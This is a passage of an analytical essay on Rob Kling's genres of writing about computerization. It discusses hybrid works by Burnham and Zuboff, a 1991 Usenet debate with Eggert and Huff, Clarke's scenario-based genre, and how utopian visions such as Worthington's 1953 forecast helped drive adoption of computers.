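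Kling reported that admirers of this genre saw it as the best of social science and the best hope of understanding computerization systematically. Others saw it as the worst of social science, finding it arcane and preferring the more concrete genre of social realism. He added that quantitative studies are less likely to capture how people's understanding shifts over time, rare but important events, or the moments when computerization becomes comical or tragic. For example, a questionnaire can show that someone's opinion changed over four months without showing what changed it.

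### Hybrid works and the 1990 test

Many works combine genres. In *The Rise of the Computer State* (1983), the journalist David Burnham investigated large data systems run by credit bureaus, medical information bureaus, police agencies and others. He based the book on dozens of interviews, as a social realist would, and Kling thought it insightful about how such systems had eroded privacy. But Burnham treated every system as an example of organizations intruding unfairly on people's lives. Kling therefore described the book as strongly anti-utopian in a social realist format. He contrasted it with Kenneth Laudon's *Dossier Society* (1986), which he counted as social realism even though it also criticizes computerized police systems.

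For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff studied several offices and the control room of a paper factory. Kling called her descriptions of what it is like to work with computers vivid and often brilliant. She also developed an argument from theories about how employers organize and control labor. Kling objected that computerization degraded work in all her white-collar cases, although the wider research showed mixed effects. He attributed this to an anti-utopian "subtext" and wrote that she had ignored many contingencies.

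In the 1990 version, Kling wrote that all of Zuboff's cases showed computerization degrading work, which would include the paper factory. In the 1994 version, he limited the claim to her white-collar cases. The correction weakens his classification, because an author who finds different results in different workplaces is doing what he wanted empirical writers to do.

Kling did not object to all hybrids. He praised *Datawars* (1987), by Kraemer and others, as a careful mixture of social realism and analytical reduction. A careful author can combine genres and avoid their problems, but interviews alone do not fix a book that always reaches the same conclusion.

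The classification test from Kling's 1990 report is useful for such books. A reader applies it by checking whether an author who dwells on problems allows for good outcomes, and whether a hopeful author identifies possible problems and their causes.

Burnham's book concentrates on problems, and one of his examples is the Parent Locator System. Officials used it to match federal and state records and find parents, usually fathers, who had gone into hiding to avoid paying child support. The obvious benefit was that children would receive money they were legally owed. Burnham could have mentioned this and still argued that the loss of privacy outweighed this benefit. According to Kling, Burnham never suggested that the system had any redeeming social value. On this example, the book fails the test and counts as anti-utopian, regardless of how many people Burnham interviewed.

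The test measures whether an author allows for different outcomes, so an author can pass it and still be wrong. If a system did nothing but harm, an accurate book about it would fail. The Parent Locator System is a fair example to use against Burnham only because it had an obvious benefit.

The two accounts of scheduling software also differ on this test. Grudin wrote about failure, but he also explained how a scheduler could succeed. Developers could aim it at groups in which everyone already keeps an electronic calendar, or add features that benefit everyone who does the work. Derfler wrote about benefits and identified the main problem, that people might not keep their calendars current. He fell short on its causes because he blamed inconvenient software and did not ask why a professional without a secretary would want to keep a calendar for the boss.

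## Why Kling expected utopian writing to dominate, and how others answered him

Kling expected far more people to read articles like Derfler's than papers like Grudin's. In the abstract of his 1990 report, he predicted a large market in the 1990s for social analyses of computerization and thought utopian ones would most likely dominate it. He repeated the forecast in 1994, adding that computer professionals and policymakers would see much less of the empirical genres.

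### Readers, writers and funders

Kling's explanation was partly that readers can easily follow the simple causes in utopian and anti-utopian stories. The empirical genres are subtler and portray a more ambiguous world, so he thought they had less power to capture the imagination.

Kling also expected technologists and journalists to produce much of the writing, and most authors to champion particular technologies or side with people who did. University computer science departments and agencies such as the National Science Foundation had to justify large research budgets, and the government had to justify national computing programs. In the 1990 report, Kling named only one such program, the High Performance Computing Initiative. By 1994 he could add a research and education network and the National Information Infrastructure. An agency seeking money for a network that hasn't been built has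 no users to study, so it has to argue from what the network might do.

Kling thought scientists and engineers had little taste for alternatives to utopian writing. Some technologists dismissed social realism as "primarily anecdotal" and had no patience for social theory. He wrote that *Science*, *Scientific American* and the publications of the engineering society IEEE rarely printed work in the empirical genres, though some journals of the Association for Computing Machinery periodically did.

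These reasons are plausible, but Kling supported his claims about frequency and influence with examples, not counts. He didn't say how many issues of *Science* he had looked through, what share of popular articles were utopian or how many people read them. His reference list includes at least three empirical studies from the ACM's magazine *Communications*, one of them Hiltz's study of computer conferencing. The same magazine printed a 1989 forecast by Detmar Straub and James Wetherbe in which office workers of the late 1990s are surrounded by "intelligent devices that speak, listen, or interact with them." Kling compared their office to a spaceship staffed with robots. Computer scientists could therefore read both empirical and utopian writing in the same magazine, and only a count would show which they read more often.

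One of Kling's examples also weakens his claim about the imagination. In a Usenet post of June 1991, he classed Tracy Kidder's *The Soul of a New Machine*, about engineers building a computer, as social realism and wrote that in such books "the details make the story." Kidder's book won a Pulitzer Prize. A realist account with strong characters and a deadline can evidently hold a large audience, even if most academic case studies can't.

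Robbin and Day read Kling as a critic, someone who analyzes the gap between popular and professional claims about technology and what happens in practice. This helps explain why he didn't count anything. A critic can show what is wrong with *The Third Wave* by reading it closely and comparing it with what researchers have found. That method works well for Kling's account of how the genres operate, but it cannot show how common each genre is. Kling therefore argued for the empirical genres, which he trusted more, mostly by interpreting texts.

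### The movements behind the writing

Another of Kling's explanations for utopian writing came from his work with Suzanne Iacono on computerization movements. In a *Book Review* of a later collection on the subject, Emma Tonkin described the movements' members as people who share a vision of how things should be and are ready to promote it.

In *Computing and Social Change*, Gimlin and Rule contrasted this idea with the view that organizations computerize to become more efficient. They reported that research on efficiency had produced ambiguous results, and cited the economist Robert Solow's remark that computing was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Kling and Iacono argued instead that the movements had "helped set the stage on which the computer industry expanded." If they were right, utopian writing matters more than it would if firms bought computers only after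 measuring the gains.

Kling (1992), in *Usability versus Computability*, drew on this work to list five assumptions made by people he called computer revolutionaries. They believe that computing is central to a reformed world, and that better computing can reform it further. They also believe that nobody loses from computerization, that more computing is better than less, with no conceptual limit on where it is appropriate, and that the main barriers to reform are perverse or undisciplined people.

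Someone who holds these beliefs has little reason to write about conflict, since they think nobody loses, or to look for a remedy other than more technology. The assumption about undisciplined people also lets them keep the other four when a system fails. If a group calendar fails, they can blame the staff who didn't keep it current, without asking who had a secretary to update it.

Kling also thought that computer scientists' training led them to overlook social questions. He quoted an ACM task force that said the fundamental question of computing was what people can efficiently automate, and he complained that it recognized only mathematical analysis. He said that tens of thousands of American students graduated in computer science every year without understanding the social assumptions they would make as designers. These graduates might well think that a study of secretaries and calendars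 was outside their field.

Kling's example from the trade press was *Byte*, a technical magazine that published hundreds of notes and articles a year on new products and techniques. It treated each product in isolation and encouraged readers to want better ones, without examining how an office gets machines of different ages and makes to work together. But a disk drive review doesn't describe computing as a way to improve society, so it isn't utopian in his sense. Much of what computer professionals read in the 1990s may have contained no social analysis, and Kling's forecast about the genres does not cover such writing.

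Kling admitted that he had put together this account of computer specialists' views informally, without a survey or systematic reading. Hara and Rosenbaum (2007) later questioned the idea of computerization movements, asking how anyone could establish whether one had succeeded. They argued that Kling and Iacono's concept was too limited to cover the range of movements, and doubted that one set of criteria could judge them all. Their doubts also affect Kling's forecast, because it is hard to measure the influence of a movement's writing without knowing what would count as success.

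### The argument on Usenet

Paul Eggert, one of the Usenet readers who criticized the 1990 version in June 1991, wrote a summary and review of it. Kling first called the summary "consistent" with his article, then said that description had been generous. He objected that Eggert portrayed him as criticizing social realists for too much detail, when he considered the detail a strength and particularism the weakness.

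When asked, Eggert suggested six other questions about a text "off the top of my head." The first three were whether its readers are experts, whether its writer is an expert, and whether it concerns what a system should do, how to do it technically, or how to check that it works. The others were whether it takes a short or long view, whether technology or the market drives it, and who sponsors it. He wrote that nobody should be surprised when authors praise their own organization's system.

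Kling replied that the questions were useful for some purposes but gave little insight into the strengths and limits of an approach, and that few were relevant to social analysis. He added that, "given Mr. Eggert's limitations," readers should examine the article for themselves. He was right about most of the questions. A reader who knows that a review of scheduling software is for novices still doesn't know who will keep the calendars. But he dismissed the question about sponsors too quickly, since his own forecast relied on agencies that need to justify their budgets and authors who champion technologies.

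In a post of 27 June, Chuck Huff, a psychologist at St. Olaf College, quoted a blunter review of Kling's article in order to answer it. The reviewer wrote that Kling favored social theory and analytical reduction, to which he had contributed, but gave little evidence that they produced new insights. The reviewer added that such studies "merely restate commonsense ideas using academic jargon," and that people involved with computerization might do better to read the other three genres and think about the big picture themselves. Huff did not name the reviewer. It was probably Eggert, whose review Kling had been disputing a few days earlier, but this is unconfirmed.

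The reviewer had a point about the evidence. The clearest discovery in Kling's article, that group calendars suit people with secretaries, comes from Grudin, whose work Kling classified as social realism. Kling presents his main example of social theory, the web model, without any finding that would surprise a manager.

Huff answered that common sense often supports both sides of a question. For example, it is common sense that technology will alienate people, because they see a screen instead of a person, and also that it will connect them, because they can talk to people they would never otherwise meet. Good research can identify the conditions under which each is likely to be true, and Huff cited work by Sara Kiesler and Lee Sproull on this question. Kling called such conditions social contingencies, so Huff gave a better short defense of the academic genres than Kling had.

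Huff was more critical of utopian and anti-utopian writing than Kling was. He called it "mostly a waste of time" because it treats all technology alike. He also criticized realists for generalizing too broadly from meager observations, almost the reverse of Kling's complaint that they don't generalize. Each criticism fits some books. Burnham drew a sweeping conclusion about data systems from the ones he investigated, while the study of classroom computing generalized little beyond its classrooms.

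Huff also suggested that the less reliable genres are popular for a reason Kling had missed. Their writers tell readers what to decide now, though with an unknown and possibly large chance of being wrong. Social scientists are careful about going beyond their data, so they give little help with any particular case. A school principal who has to decide on a computer order by Friday may therefore pick the confident book without being enchanted by it. Huff advised reading some of each kind or, if time was short, reading reviews of the social science and then making an informed guess.

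### Convention, belief or interest

By 1994 there were three explanations for what a utopian author leaves out. In Kling's theory of genre, conventions make some subjects hard to discuss. His work with Iacono suggests a second explanation, belief, since an author who thinks nobody loses from computerization won't look for people who do. Eggert's question about sponsors suggests a third, vested interest.

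Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, is a good example of a writer whose interests may have shaped his predictions. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, he predicted that cuff links or earrings might soon communicate by low-orbiting satellite. The historian Thomas Haigh pointed out in *We Have Never Been Digital*, a 2014 column for Communications of the ACM, that Negroponte was then on the board of Motorola, which put billions of dollars into a network of such satellites. The business collapsed within months of its launch in 1998. Haigh suggested that the prediction perhaps shows how visions of the future promote the interests of the visionary. Interest doesn't explain the whole book, though, since Negroponte also expected schools to become more like museums and playgrounds, a prediction that would have done little to promote satellites.

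Self-interest also does not explain anti-utopian writing well. Weizenbaum had no product to sell when he attacked computerized databases, yet he was as one-sided as a vendor would be and left out their virtues. Self-interest does not explain Kling's own position well either. In his 1990 report, he acknowledged a grant from the National Science Foundation, one of the agencies he described as needing to justify their spending on computing, yet he criticized the kind of writing that would have helped it do so.

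Belief explains Burnham's one-sidedness better than convention does. He worked as a social realist and still found nothing good to say about the Parent Locator System. If convention had been the main cause, a change of method should have led him to notice the benefit he left out. He seems to have brought his conviction about privacy into the interviews.

Genre convention best explains the features that opposing writers share. Weizenbaum disagreed with *The Fifth Generation*, by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, about nearly everything, and his stake in artificial intelligence differed from theirs. Yet all three wrote about the future with few qualifications. Neither a shared belief nor a shared sponsor explains this. It could still be a habit of anyone who argues hard for a cause, in which case calling it a genre convention adds little.

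A proper test would compare pieces that one author wrote about the same technology in different forms, such as a magazine forecast and an investigative report. If the author's doubts appeared only in the report, that would be good evidence that convention kept them out of the forecast. Kling observed that journalists write both realist and utopian stories, so suitable pairs probably existed, but he didn't look for them.

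### Technologies that nobody uses yet

Kling admitted that social realists had no systematic way to analyze powerful technologies that people were not yet using, which is the hardest problem for his preference. The empirical genres all rest on what he called "the empiricist's faith" that studying the world as it is can teach us about worlds that might be. He conceded that this faith is always open to debate if the technology or the social arrangements change substantially.

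This difficulty partly explains the dominance he complained about. When a government decides whether to fund a new network, the network has no users to interview. Utopian and anti-utopian authors have something to offer at that stage, while ethnographers can only study older systems. They can observe the new one only after the money has been spent.

Older systems can still help people judge new ones. Grudin's question about who does the extra work and who benefits applies to a system that exists only as a proposal. Someone could have asked it about group calendars before any existed. The answer would have identified a condition the designers needed to meet, though it would not have been a forecast.

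In a passage that is not in the 1990 report, Kling wrote that it was tempting to explore new genres that would combine the richness of social realism with utopian writing's focus on the future. He did not describe one or give an example. He also warned against hoping that a new genre could answer every critical question, since it would have its own conventions.

Kling returned to the scheme with Roberta Lamb in a 1997 chapter on visions of electronic publishing and digital libraries. They kept the five genres and the definition of genre, including its examples of romantic comedies and horror films. They saw great potential in work that combined the generalizing power of social theory with "an empirical grounding." Such work could apply lessons from one library to another, but researchers would still need libraries to observe.

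Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, started from that chapter in *Instrumentalist Futurism* (1997) and proposed another genre. He prepared the paper for *The Information Society*, the journal Kling then edited. Clarke argued that technologies not yet invented and organizations not yet formed are "by definition, not available for observation," so the empirical genres are severely limited as guides to the future. He thought utopian and anti-utopian authors communicated well but gave their readers tunnel vision.

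Clarke's remedy was to use both attitudes deliberately. The author describes a credible future scene, or works through how a technology might change a setting, and includes both hopeful and dark developments. The tone should be "depictive" rather than predictive, so the author never implies that the scene will happen or is even likely. The aim is to help people form a strategy or policy, and Clarke was open about having an agenda.

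Kling gave examples from his own work. In September 1992, he wrote an imaginary status report on administrative computing at the Australian National University, dated September 2001. He included hopeful elements to show opportunities and troubling incidents to suggest precautions. For consulting clients, he and a colleague wrote "high road" and "low road" scenarios, which showed why a technology was attractive and which risks the client would have to manage. By contrast, he described his papers on surveillance as strongly anti-utopian in tone, with later sections on how people could control or subvert the technology.

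Clarke's method addresses the flaw Kling called fatal, because an author who presents two outcomes can't easily treat either as certain. Clarke also wanted readers to consider what would decide between them. But Kling had said he was not asking for a balance between romance and tragedy, and a pair of scenarios can be exactly that. For example, group calendars might save everyone time on the high road, while managers might use them to watch their staff on the low road. Both scenarios would leave out the question of who has a secretary. The pair is useful only if the author says which conditions lead to each road.

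Clarke's genre also has a convention that could mislead readers, as Kling would have predicted: its optimistic and pessimistic scenarios must both be dramatic enough to support a policy conclusion. In most cases, offices acquired group calendars that people then rarely used. A client who had prepared for both success and abuse could still have wasted money on one. Clarke offered no evidence that his clients made better decisions than those who had read only one kind of scenario, so his genre remains a reasonable proposal that he had not tested.

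### Visions that help bring machines into use

Kling mostly judged utopian writing by whether it describes the world reliably, but his later work with Lamb also concerned its effects. In *Bits of Cities*, Kling and Lamb (1996) examined utopian visions and social power in electronic communities and in communities tied to a place. The title of the French version, published in 1998, translates as "How utopian visions structure social power in physical space and in cyberspace." This is a larger claim than the one about misinformed readers, because it means that visions help determine who has power.

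Haigh, a historian of technology, made a related point. He argued that talk of a computer revolution was more than "cultural froth" because building a shared vision was central to bringing an unfamiliar machine into American working life. He cited Kling's work on computerization movements and the work of Patrice Flichy, who calls such shared visions "imaginaires" and has documented their importance in the spread of the internet in the 1990s.

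Haigh also used the term "rupture talk," which Gabrielle Hecht coined in her study of France's enthusiasm for nuclear technology in the 1950s, for the promise that a new technology will break with history altogether. Anyone who accepts that promise has a reason to ignore precedents, including those that suggest change will be slower or more uneven. Most of what is known about social contingencies comes from earlier technologies, so advocates have a motive for leaving these contingencies out that has little to do with genre.

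Haigh's best example is from 1953. W. B. Worthington, a business systems specialist at Hughes Aircraft, told a meeting of his colleagues that the coming changes would go far beyond those brought by printing. No American company had yet used a computer for administrative work. Worthington warned that the first firm in each industry to do so would cut its overhead to a fraction of its former level and "run rings around his competition," so most firms had to start at once. He soon left his job to become a consultant on the electronic future.

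Hundreds of companies computerized before anyone had shown that it would pay. The results almost always disappointed at first, which fits Kling's remark that organizations following utopian blueprints often pay more and get less. Yet the warning could help cause the rush it described. Managers who believed the warning had a reason to buy a computer, and each purchase gave their competitors more reason to believe it. But the purchases could not make Worthington right about the overhead, and the new machines needed more people to run them than anyone had anticipated.
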